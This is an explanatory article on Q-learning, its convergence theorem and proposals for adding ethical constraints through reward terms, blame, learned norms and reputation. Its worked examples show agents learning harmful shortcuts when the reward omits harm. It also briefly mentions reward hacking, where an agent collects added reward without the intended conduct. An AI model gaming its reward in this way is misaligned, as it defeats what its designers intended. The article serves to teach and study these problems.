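# Q-learning with ethical constraints

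## How Q-learning works and what it is guaranteed to find

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which a computer program (the agent) learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). Designers set the agent's task by choosing the reward, a number the agent receives after every action, and the agent learns to collect as much of it as it can. The reward is the agent's only evidence of what is good or bad. If a course of action harms somebody and the reward does not reflect the harm, the agent will learn to take that course whenever it brings more reward than the alternatives.

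Researchers have proposed several ways to make a Q-learning agent respect human values, and "ethical Q-learning" is not the name of any one method. Some proposals add an ethical term to the reward. Some treat ethics as a limit on what the agent may do in pursuit of its task, or give ethics higher priority than the task. Others forbid certain actions when the agent is choosing what to do, or have the agent learn values from people. Each proposal changes some part of the standard algorithm, and its merits depend largely on how much of the algorithm's mathematical guarantee still holds after the change.

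### The decision problem

Q-learning applies to problems that can be described as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions it can take in each state. Transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent receives a reward after each action, and a discount factor, written γ (gamma), sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

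"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Designers have to describe the state fully enough for this to hold. If a robot's battery level affects what happens next, for example, the state has to include it.

A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards, and that figure is the return, the discounted sum

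G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at once, 9 if one step later and 8.1 if two steps later. Discounting expresses a preference for early rewards. It also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. Since chance may affect both the rewards and the transitions, the agent aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes.

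The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action in a given state and following a given policy from then on. The most useful Q-values are the optimal ones, which assume that the agent will act as well as possible after the first step. They satisfy an equation that refers back to itself:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the average immediate reward, the sum runs over every possible next state s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best that can follow it. An agent that has the optimal Q-values doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can look up the entries for its current state and take the action with the largest one. Several policies may tie for best, but the optimal Q-values are unique (Watkins and Dayan, 1992, *Q-Learning*).

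Long before Q-learning, mathematicians could solve such equations by dynamic programming if they knew all the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. In his recollections, *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins describes finding these methods in a 1962 textbook in the library at Philips, where he then worked, and noticing that they did not look like learning. He wondered what would happen to a small animal or agent in an MDP whose structure it did not know, if it could observe only its current state, the action it took, the reward it received and the next state. Q-learning was the simplest of his answers.

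### The shortcut and the detour

A very small MDP can show both the algorithm and the ethical difficulty. The agent begins in a state called Start, where it has two actions. "Shortcut" takes it straight to the goal for a reward of 10, but it injures someone on the way, and the reward does not reflect the injury. "Detour" takes it to a second state, Middle, for a reward of 0. The only action in Middle, "go", leads to the goal for a reward of 10 and injures nobody. Reaching the goal ends the run, or episode, and the next episode begins at Start. The discount factor is 0.9.

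The optimal Q-values are 10 for "go" in Middle, 10 for "shortcut", and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for "detour". The best policy for this reward is therefore to take the shortcut, though the two routes would tie without discounting (γ = 1). The calculation leaves out the injury, so the Q-values would be the same however many people the shortcut injured.

### The update

The agent does not know these values at the outset. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, fills it with arbitrary starting numbers, and corrects one entry after every step:

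Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The expression r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value. It adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action in s′, according to the current table. If s′ ends the episode, the second term is zero because nothing can follow. Subtracting the old entry from the new estimate gives the error, which is positive if the action turned out better than the old entry and negative if worse. The step size α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. At 0 the agent would learn nothing, and at 1 the new estimate would replace the old entry entirely.

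The new estimate depends partly on other estimates, which may be badly wrong early in training. Information about a distant reward therefore travels backwards through the table one step at a time. Suppose that α = 0.5, every entry starts at 0, and the agent takes the detour in three successive episodes.

| Episode | Q(Start, detour) after the episode | Q(Middle, go) after the episode |
|---|---|---|
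| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

In the first episode the detour brings no reward and leads to a state whose only entry is still 0, so the detour's own entry stays at 0. The agent then takes "go", receives 10, and moves the entry for "go" halfway from 0 to 10. In the second episode the entry for "go" is 5 when the agent takes the detour, so the detour's entry becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25. In the third it becomes 2.25 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25) = 4.5. After ten such episodes it would be about 8.9, close to the true value of 9. The shortcut's entry rises faster because its reward is immediate. It goes to 5 on the first try, then to 7.5 and 8.75, and approaches 10.

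Q-learning is called model-free because the agent learns which actions are good without using transition probabilities or building a model of its environment.

### Exploration

The update rule specifies how the agent learns from an experience, but not which experiences it should seek out. An agent that always takes the action with the highest current entry can settle on a poor choice early. In the example, a purely greedy agent that breaks ties at random has a one in four chance of taking the detour in both of its first two episodes. Its entry for the detour will then be 2.25, while the entry for the untried route will still be 0, so it will take the detour forever. Nobody gets hurt, but the agent has failed by the standard of the reward because it never finds the route with the higher reward.

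The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration. With a small probability ε (epsilon), the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest entry. If ε is 0.1 and there are two actions, the agent takes the action with the higher entry 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An agent stuck on the detour will then try the shortcut about once in twenty episodes. The detour's entry can never rise above 9 under the settings used here, while the shortcut's entry reaches 9.375 on the fourth try. After at most four tries, each causing an injury, the agent therefore permanently prefers the shortcut. The greedy agent had avoided causing harm only because it had not learned how much the shortcut was worth.

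Choosing how to explore is harder than the simple epsilon rule suggests. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins illustrates this with a 500-by-500 grid containing a target and a puddle where all rewards are negative. Partway through learning, with ε at 0.1, high values have spread unevenly outwards from the target, and the agent keeps to suboptimal "path habits" in regions it has already visited often. Starting the table with values that are too high would break these habits by making every untried action look attractive, but in a large state space it makes the agent explore far too much. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning supplies only half an algorithm and that controlling exploration is the other half.

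### The convergence theorem

The thesis of 1989 contained a sketch of a proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out to Watkins that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, the strong sense in which one would want it, and the two men published a corrected proof in 1992. The theorem of Watkins and Dayan concerns a finite MDP, with a discount factor below 1, and an agent that stores its estimates in a table. It has the following conditions:

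- The rewards are bounded: there is some number that no reward exceeds in size.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair of state and action, the step sizes used on successive tries add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

Under these conditions, every entry in the table converges to its optimal Q-value with probability 1. The result also holds without discounting if every run is certain to end in a goal state eventually.

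The first half of the condition on step sizes ensures that the corrections together are large enough to overcome any starting value. The second half ensures that they shrink quickly enough for random variation to average out. A step size of 1 on the first try, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on meets both halves, and in a one-step problem it makes each entry the average of the rewards so far. A constant α of 0.5 doesn't meet the second half, which is harmless in the shortcut example because nothing there is random. But if the shortcut gave a reward of 0 or 20 depending on a coin toss, its entry would keep moving up and down with the latest toss instead of settling at 10.

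The theorem requires infinite repetition, which no real agent achieves. Watkins and Dayan concede that this may be considered a strong condition, but answer that no method could be sure of finding the optimal policy with less when outcomes are random. The agent may explore well or badly, and may perform poorly throughout, so long as it keeps trying every action in every state. The maximum in the update refers to the best next action in the table, whatever the agent does next, so the agent can learn the value of an excellent policy while following a poor one. Researchers call such a method off-policy.

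In their proof, Watkins and Dayan treat each step of experience as a card that records the state, action, reward, next state and step size. The cards are stacked in order above a bottom card that holds the table's starting values. This deck defines an artificial decision process that works like a card game. To take action a in state s, a player goes down from the top until a card with that state and action turns up, then flips a biased coin whose chance of heads is the step size on the card. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. Watkins and Dayan show that the entries in the agent's table are exactly the optimal Q-values of this game. They then show that as the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real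 MDP, so its optimal values must approach the real ones too. The construction also helps explain the shortcut agent's result, since each card for the shortcut records a reward of 10 and has no place to record an injury.

Convergence proofs in this field have a history of errors, including some in peer-reviewed work. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, produced the first proof of Q-learning's convergence that a computer has checked line by line, using the proof assistant Lean. Early proofs assumed that the agent keeps a separate step-size count for every state-action pair, which working programs rarely do. Zhang's proof instead uses one schedule for the whole table, 1/(t + 2)^ν at time t, with ν between 2/3 and 1. It also requires the agent to gather its experience under a single fixed policy that can get from any state-action pair to any other and does not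 cycle through them at regular intervals. This excludes epsilon-greedy exploration, because the favourite action changes as the table changes. Zhang lists changing behaviour policies among the harder cases still to be formalised, but the 1992 theorem does cover them, provided its own conditions hold. There is therefore little reason to doubt the classical result, although the machine-checked proof does not fully cover Q-learning as people run it.

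The theorem's only requirement on the reward is that it be bounded. The proof holds whether or not the reward measures the right thing, and even if it leaves out something terrible. In the limit, the agent finds the best policy for the reward it was given, so when it learns to take the shortcut, the algorithm has worked correctly. Better exploration, more training or a more careful proof would only make that outcome more certain. It seems fairer to call this a division of labour than a defect of Q-learning, since the designers are responsible for the reward and the algorithm maximises it. If the designers write the injury into the reward as a bounded penalty, and the problem is still a finite MDP, the guarantee applies to the new reward with no change to the proof.

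### Two relatives: SARSA and deep Q-learning

A good deal of the experimental work on ethical agents uses close relatives of Q-learning. The nearest is SARSA, which researchers trace to a Cambridge technical report by Rummery and Niranjan (1994). Its update differs in one term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action that the agent actually chooses in the new state, even if it is exploring, whereas Q-learning would use the action with the highest value in the table. SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. It is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy the agent is following.

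To see the difference, suppose that Middle in the running example had a second action, "stray", which ended the episode with no reward. Q-learning would still value the detour at 9, because its update uses the value of the best action at Middle, which is "go". An agent exploring with ε = 0.1 would stray 5% of the time, so SARSA would value Middle at 9.5 on average and the detour at 8.55.

This difference changes the route the agent learns in a standard demonstration called the cliff walk. The agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and the direct path runs along the edge of a cliff, where stepping off gives a reward of −100. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the path along the edge, which is optimal for an agent that takes no random steps, but the agent occasionally falls off because it is still exploring. SARSA learns a longer path away from the edge and collects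 more reward during training. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods learn the optimal path.

SARSA is more cautious than Q-learning only about losses that the reward records, so its caution does not necessarily make it more ethical. It keeps away from the cliff because the reward penalizes falling, but it learns to take the shortcut, just as Q-learning does, because the reward does not penalize the injury there. SARSA's convergence is also more complicated to prove. Singh and colleagues observe that an off-policy method can, at least in principle, separate exploration from control. A convergence proof for an on-policy method such as SARSA has to specify the exploration in more detail, because the agent's actions feed directly into the update.

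Deep Q-learning is used when there are too many states for a table. A table for Watkins's grid of 250,000 cells, with four directions of movement, would already need a million entries, and an agent that steers by camera images would rarely meet the same state twice. Function approximation replaces the table with a model with adjustable parameters, now usually a neural network, which takes the state as input and estimates a Q-value for each action. Experience in one state then also changes the estimates for similar states. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the network's estimate and the usual target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). To make training more stable, the agent stores past steps and learns from random samples of them, which breaks up the correlation between consecutive steps, and it computes the targets from a copy of the network that it updates only occasionally.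 In 2015 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that such an agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), had reached a level comparable to that of a professional games tester across 49 Atari video games. The 1992 theorem does not extend to these agents, and Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are not stored in a table. The theorem also does not apply to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more distantly related method used in some of the ethical experiments, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly instead of choosing actions by comparing Q-values.

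### Where ethics can enter

Nothing in the update or the theorem keeps the agent from taking the shortcut, so designers have to change the set-up, which they can do in four places.

The most direct way to add an ethical constraint is through the reward. The designers keep the task reward, the 10 points for reaching the goal, and add an ethical reward multiplied by a number w, the ethical weight. The ethical reward is negative whenever the agent commits a violation, which means breaking a stated ethical rule such as "injure nobody". The agent then runs ordinary Q-learning on the sum, so what it learns depends on what the designers count as a violation and how large they make w.

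They can also keep the two separate and treat avoiding injuries as its own objective, with its own estimates. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the task reward while keeping the expected number of injuries, or some other cost, within a limit. A lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives strictly, so the agent uses the task reward only to choose between options that are equal on injuries. Both approaches change the definition of the best policy, and the agent can no longer find that policy just by picking the largest entry in a single table.

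A third approach leaves the reward unchanged and alters how the agent chooses actions. Before the agent compares its Q-values at Start, a component called an action filter removes "shortcut" from the options or lowers its score, so the agent takes the detour. This works only if the filter can identify in advance which actions lead to harm.

All of these changes assume that somebody has already decided that the injury matters and has expressed that decision in a form a program can use. The source of the values is therefore a fourth point where ethics can enter. Instead of relying on rules written by designers, an agent can learn from what people do, or from their judgements about what it has done, to estimate which acts they would condemn. That estimate then influences the agent's behaviour as a reward, a separate objective or a filter on actions.

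## Adding an ethical term to the reward

Designers who put ethics into the reward leave the algorithm alone and replace the task reward r with

r + w·e

Here e is the ethical reward for the same step and w is the ethical weight. In the shortcut example, e is −1 when the agent injures someone and 0 otherwise. Designers can also make e positive to reward praiseworthy acts, such as stopping to help.

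Adding an ethical term, e, to the reward changes only one line of the program. It works with any algorithm that learns from a reward, so designers can move from a table to a neural network without rethinking the ethics. Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem still holds if e is bounded and depends only on the current step. So for a rule such as "keep your promises", the state has to record what the agent has promised.

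The agent also learns to anticipate harm, because Q-learning passes later penalties back to earlier actions just as it does later rewards. Suppose that Start had a third action, "alley", which leads to a passage where the only way to reach the goal injures someone. Entering the alley hurts nobody, so a check on that action alone would not flag it. But if w is 2, the last step has a reward of 10 − 2 = 8, which gives "alley" a value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the agent prefers the detour, which has a value of 9.

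A weighted sum also lets an agent choose when every option does some harm. If every route injures somebody, an agent with an absolute ban on injuries has no permitted action, but one that loses w points per injury takes the route with the fewest injuries, other things being equal.

### What the weight depends on

With the ethical term, the shortcut is worth 10 − w and the detour is still worth 9. The agent therefore learns to take the detour if w is greater than 1. The threshold moves, however, when the designers change parts of the problem unrelated to how bad the injury is.

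| Version of the example | Shortcut | Detour | Detour wins if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (goal worth 10, γ = 0.9) | 10 − w | 9 | 1 |
| Goal worth 100 | 100 − w | 90 | 10 |
| γ = 0.5 | 10 − w | 5 | 5 |
| Detour ten steps longer than the shortcut | 10 − w | 3.49 | 6.51 |
| Injury takes effect ten steps after the shortcut | 10 − 0.35w | 9 | 2.87 |

In the first four rows, the threshold is R(1 − γᵏ), where R is the reward at the goal and k is the number of extra steps the detour takes. This threshold does not depend on the injury. A weight of 2 protects people in the original problem but in no other row. The last row assumes that the episode continues until the injury takes effect. Discounting then shrinks the penalty, as it does all future rewards, so the agent treats a delayed injury as a smaller one.

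The ethical meaning of the weight w depends on the reward scale and the discount factor. Setting w to 2 makes one injury as bad as losing two points of task reward, and the designers chose the size of a point for convenience. If they switched from measuring profit in euros to cents without adjusting w, a hundredth of the profit would be enough to offset the penalty for an injury.

In a problem this small, you can find a sufficient weight by hand. Larger problems need a general method for calculating one. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) surveyed the existing approaches and knew of none that guaranteed an agent would learn ethical behaviour.

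### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers were adding terms to rewards before they had ethical reasons to do so, mostly to speed up learning. An agent that receives a reward only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so designers give it extra rewards for making progress, a practice called reward shaping. The risk is that the agent will pursue the extra rewards and neglect the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a class of bonuses that carries no such risk. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ (phi), and gives the agent a bonus of

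γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′.

These bonuses cancel along any route. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later, a loss that discounting reduces to γΦ(s′). If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses sum to −Φ(s), where s is the state where the route began. They therefore lower the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), and don't change the order of the actions.

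Suppose a designer tries to steer the agent onto the safe route by giving Middle a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. Taking the detour now earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but "go" then subtracts 5, so the detour is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9, as before. The shortcut is still worth 10, so the agent still takes it and injures someone.

If the designer dropped the loss on leaving Middle and just gave the agent 4.5 points each time it entered, the detour would be worth 13.5 and would be the best route. But if Middle also had an action leading back to Start, the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly. Going back and forth forever would be worth 4.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 23.7, so the agent would never reach the goal. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that were not potential-based. With the potential-based bonus, the agent loses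 5 points when it goes back one step later. After discounting, that loss is worth 4.5, which cancels the gain from entering.

Conversely, they proved that any change to the reward other than a potential-based bonus or a positive linear rescaling may alter which policy is best, unless one knows more about the particular MDP. Shaping is meant to leave the best policy unchanged, but an ethical term meant to change the agent's conduct has to alter it, so the term must lie outside the class that Ng and colleagues proved safe. The injury penalty lies outside that class because it falls on only one of the two routes. The shortcut and the detour start in the same state and end at the same goal, so a potential-based bonus would change the value of both by the same amount.

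A penalty must fall outside the potential-based class to change which policy is best, but not every penalty outside the class does so. With w = 0.5, for example, the penalty is not potential-based, yet the shortcut still scores higher, by 9.5 to 9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. A designer who wants an ethical term to change the best policy must give up the assurance that those changes offer, and so accepts some risk of reward hacking, in which the agent earns the added reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

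### Taking ordinary behaviour as the standard

Somebody still has to decide what e should be in each state. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that e is hard to write by hand because nobody can list every situation that might raise an ethical question, and because the right judgement may change with the circumstances. Their alternative relies on the assumption that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. Joggers, shoppers and commuters have different goals, but hardly any of them push past an injured person. If nearly everyone avoids an act regardless of their goal, the agent should probably avoid it too.

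The method compares two policies. From records of what people did in each state, it estimates the probability that a person would take each action there. It then converts the agent's current Q-values into probabilities, with higher values receiving higher probabilities. The gap between the two is their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / H(a)]

where P(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a, H(a) is the human probability, and the sum runs over the actions available in the state. D is zero when the two policies agree. The ethical term for an action is then as follows:

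- If the agent is more likely than people to take the action, and the human probability is below a threshold close to zero, the agent receives a penalty of D times a constant.
- If the agent is less likely than people to take the action, and the human probability is above a high threshold, the agent receives a bonus of D times another constant.
- In all other cases the term is zero.

The thresholds keep the agent from imitating human choices that have no ethical significance. For example, if a shopper turns left half the time, the agent gets no bonus for turning left. Although Wu and Lin call their method ethics shaping, the bonus is not potential-based. A potential-based bonus would not change which policies are optimal, so it could not make an ethical policy optimal if the original reward favored an unethical one.

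The penalty depends on how unusual the agent's behaviour is, which is a rough guide to how harmful it is, and it changes as the agent learns. Suppose people take the shortcut 1% of the time, both constants are 1, and the agent currently takes the shortcut with 90% probability. D is then about 3.8, easily enough to make the detour more attractive. Once the agent's probability has fallen to 30%, D is only about 0.8, which no longer outweighs the shortcut's one-point advantage. The agent may settle at a probability where the penalty and the advantage balance, but the 1992 theorem does not guarantee this, because it assumes that the average reward for an action in a given state stays the same throughout learning.

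Wu and Lin tested the method with SARSA, the on-policy relative of Q-learning. In their "Grab a Milk" task, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk from the opposite corner. It receives 20 points for the milk and loses a point for every other step. The grid also contains 16 babies, 5 of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet, but neither affects the task reward. The 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long, all earn the same task reward, so the robot has many ways to treat the babies better while losing few or no points.

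With the ethical term, the robot stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned the task about as quickly as it did without the term. It also comforted more babies than the people in the data did. Wu and Lin explain that those people reacted only to babies next to them, while the robot's Q-values propagated the bonus back to earlier steps on the route, so it could plan a path past several babies.

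Task performance and ethics conflict more sharply in two driving tasks. In one, the agent loses 20 points for colliding with another car and gains half a point for driving straight. It also encounters wounded cats, which do not affect its task reward. Adding the ethical term greatly reduced the number of cats it hit, with no significant change in collisions or cumulative reward. In the other, elderly people with dementia are trapped in traffic, and the agent rescues them by driving through their positions. With the ethical term, it rescued many more of them but performed the driving task slightly worse.

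The "human" data in all three tasks came from simulated people whom Wu and Lin had programmed with the relevant rules. In the milk task, the simulated people wandered at random but obeyed the rules about babies with a probability of 0.95. The experiments therefore show that the method can teach an agent a norm that is already clear in the data, but they don't test whether records of real people would show it as clearly. The agent would also learn bad habits that are common in the data.

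### Rewards drawn from moral theories

The ethical term can also come from moral philosophy. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) built rewards from several moral theories and had Q-learning agents with different rewards play against one another. In each game, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best known of these games, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

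The agents stored their Q-values in tables, and the state consisted of both players' previous moves. A selfish agent received the game's own payoffs. For the others, the moral reward replaced the payoff altogether, so these experiments did not test a weighted sum. They showed what each ethical term does when no task reward competes with it. The utilitarian agent received the sum of both players' payoffs. An agent with the virtue of equality received 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum, and one with the virtue of kindness received 5 points whenever it cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives the following rewards:

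| Agent's move, opponent's move | Game payoffs (agent, opponent) | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A deontological agent, which judges acts by a norm, lost 5 points for defecting against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise received nothing. A mixed agent received a reward that weighted equality and kindness equally.

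Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times. By the end, the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents cooperated in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both with one another and with the selfish agent, which defected. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, selfish or equality-minded opponents still exploited these four types of agent 56–57% of the time.

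As the table shows, the utilitarian agent lets this happen because it earns 5 by cooperating with a defector and only 4 by defecting, since the opponent's gain counts as much as its own loss. Q-learning found the best policy for this reward, but that policy has no defence against exploitation. The equality agent, by contrast, earns its maximum reward of 1 whether both players cooperate and get 3 or both defect and get 2. It and the selfish agent defected against each other in every run, and two equality agents did so in half of their runs. The equality agent also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, though Tennant and colleagues found that it slowly learned to cooperate with longer training.

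The deontological agent's generosity toward defectors is harder to attribute to its reward. The norm penalizes only defecting against a cooperator, so after the opponent has defected, cooperating and defecting both bring 0, and the highest future reward available after either is also 0. Tennant and colleagues started every table entry at 0, so the entries for the two actions stay tied. The agent's generosity must therefore come from something other than the reward, most likely the way the program breaks ties.

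A term's weight may be a poor guide to its effect on the agent's behavior. With equality and kindness weighted equally, the mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the purely kind agent, so a designer who expected an equal compromise would have misjudged it. Only a very high weight on equality made it more defensive.

Although selfish agents can exploit moral ones, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) reports that in mixed populations, certain types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards more cooperation.

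Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied the same approach to a language model, Google's small Gemma2-2b-it. They trained it with PPO instead of Q-learning, mostly against an opponent that copied the model's previous move. One version used a true weighted sum, the game payoff minus 3 points for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated. Over five training runs, this model cooperated and defected about equally often, but it learned not to defect against cooperators. The three-point penalty outweighed the one point it could gain in the game by doing so.

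Moral rewards could also partly undo a selfish strategy that a model had already learned. Researchers trained a model on the game payoffs for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. In later tests, it played much like models that had received only moral rewards.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games with different payoffs. The model with the deontological reward almost never defected against a cooperator in these games. The utilitarian model, whose training reward was the sum of the payoffs, cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where defection would have produced a higher total. They suggest that it had learned to favour cooperation itself, rather than the highest total, because cooperation was always the best choice in the one game it trained on.

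### Penalising only the harm the agent causes

A larger weight does not help if the harm will happen whatever the agent does. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) gives the example of a camper in a dry forest. Camping at a safe site brings a reward of 10, while camping at a more convenient but unsafe site brings 20 and starts a forest fire. The penalty for a fire is 100. A pyromaniac will sooner or later burn the forest down anyway, so the total is −90 for safe camping and −80 for unsafe camping. A standard Q-learning agent therefore learns to camp at the unsafe site. Raising the penalty to a million would not change its choice, because the penalty applies to both options.

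Herlau's remedy is a variant of Q-learning that penalises the agent only for fires it is to blame for. The designers have to supply a causal model in advance, which lists the relevant variables and how each depends on the others. Under the theory of actual causation, one may test whether the camper caused the fire by supposing that the pyromaniac did nothing. Whether the forest burns then depends on the unsafe campfire, so the campfire counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, the pyromaniac's act counts as a cause when he starts the fire. The more obvious test, whether the forest would have survived if the camper had acted differently, would clear the camper because the pyromaniac would have burned the forest anyway.

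The agent must then learn which of these causes it can influence. Herlau defines its blame for an event roughly as

blame = 1 − (expected steps until the event, given the action) / (longest expected delay open to the agent)

An action that brings a fire forward from twenty steps away to one step away would have a blame of 0.95. If the agent can't delay the event, its blame is 0. The algorithm learns the expected times with an update similar to Q-learning's. It also carries forward the longest delay that was available earlier in the episode, so that the agent can't escape blame by behaving well after a catastrophic act. When a fire occurs, the algorithm multiplies the 100-point penalty by the agent's highest blame for any single cause.

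Herlau trained 50 agents of each kind on a version in which the pyromaniac had a 10% chance of striking at each step. The agents with the blame-based penalty learned to camp safely and averaged a return of −90.0 on the original rewards, compared with −80.0 for the standard agents. The method also learned to assign blame correctly, estimating it at 0.989 for unsafe camping and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's act.

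When Herlau made the agent's actions sometimes fail to take effect, the estimated blame for unsafe camping fell to 0.741, though the choice was just as reckless. The method also still relies on a weight for blame. If the unsafe site brought 120 points instead of 20, its reward minus the penalty of about 99 would exceed the safe site's 10 points, and the agent would burn down the forest despite estimating that it would be to blame. Herlau acknowledges that the agent trades blame against cost. The convergence theorem also doesn't directly apply, because the penalty depends on the history of the episode and on estimates that change during learning.

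### Multiplying the reward by a reputation

Designers can also make the task reward depend on the agent's conduct, instead of subtracting a penalty. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a reputation between 0 and 1 that records how well it has complied with a set of norms. Positive task rewards are multiplied by the reputation, so an agent with a reputation of 0 gets no positive reward. Negative rewards grow as the reputation falls, and double when it reaches 0. A serious violation reduces the reputation to 0 immediately. Compliant steps restore it, slowly at first and then faster, at a rate the designers choose.

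This removes the dependence on the reward scale. The agent that takes the shortcut injures someone and its reputation falls to 0, so the shortcut is worth 0 and the detour is worth 9. If the goal were worth 100, the shortcut would still be worth 0 and the detour would be worth 90. Varys and colleagues also include the reputation in the state, because the theorem requires the state to include anything that affects the reward. When actions are discrete and each violation sets the reputation to 0, the reputation can take only a finite number of values, so the problem remains a finite MDP.

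The rate of forgiveness now serves the same function as the weight. Varys and colleagues show this in a grid world where social norms forbid walking on a lawn. The agent loses a point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. They calculated the return of three fixed routes, two crossing the lawn and one going round it.

| Compliant steps needed to restore reputation | Worst offender | Milder offender | Compliant route |
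|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

If forgiveness takes four steps, the route with the worst violation earns the highest return, because it crosses the lawn early and the agent's reputation has recovered by the time it reaches the goal. If forgiveness takes five steps, the agent on that route arrives with a reputation of only 0.26 and loses most of the reward. The route with the milder violation leaves more time to recover, so the compliant route earns the most only when forgiveness takes nine steps. The compliant route's return is the same however long forgiveness takes, so designers can slow forgiveness until that route earns the most.

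The reward an agent loses for a violation therefore depends on how much it could earn before it regains its reputation. If a long stretch without rewards follows an injury, the agent can regain its reputation in that time and lose nothing. A fixed penalty would still reduce its total reward.

Varys and colleagues also tested the method in a traffic simulator, where a deep Q-learning agent had to cross a busy junction and the task reward encouraged speed. A separate layer enforced mandatory traffic and safety rules by replacing any action that broke them with the closest permitted one. The agent also had social norms about how people speed up and slow down, which came from a model trained on simulated drivers and were enforced only through the reputation.

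When reputation took 4 or 15 steps to recover, the agent crossed in about 200 time steps, faster than the simulated drivers, who took 217–225. When recovery took 45 steps, about a fifth of the journey, the agent took 225 on average and waited at the junction as the drivers did. There was no statistically significant difference between its behaviour and theirs. This is only limited evidence of human-like driving, because the drivers followed the same simulator model that supplied the safety rules.

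An agent with only the mandatory rules crossed the junction in 150 steps by accelerating aggressively. Another agent, with only the learned social norms and no layer to block dangerous actions, accelerated much as the drivers did but went through the junction without stopping and finished in about 160 steps. It lost reputation for departing from the norms, but even with forgiveness at its slowest setting, the time it saved outweighed the reward it lost.

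## How large the ethical weight must be

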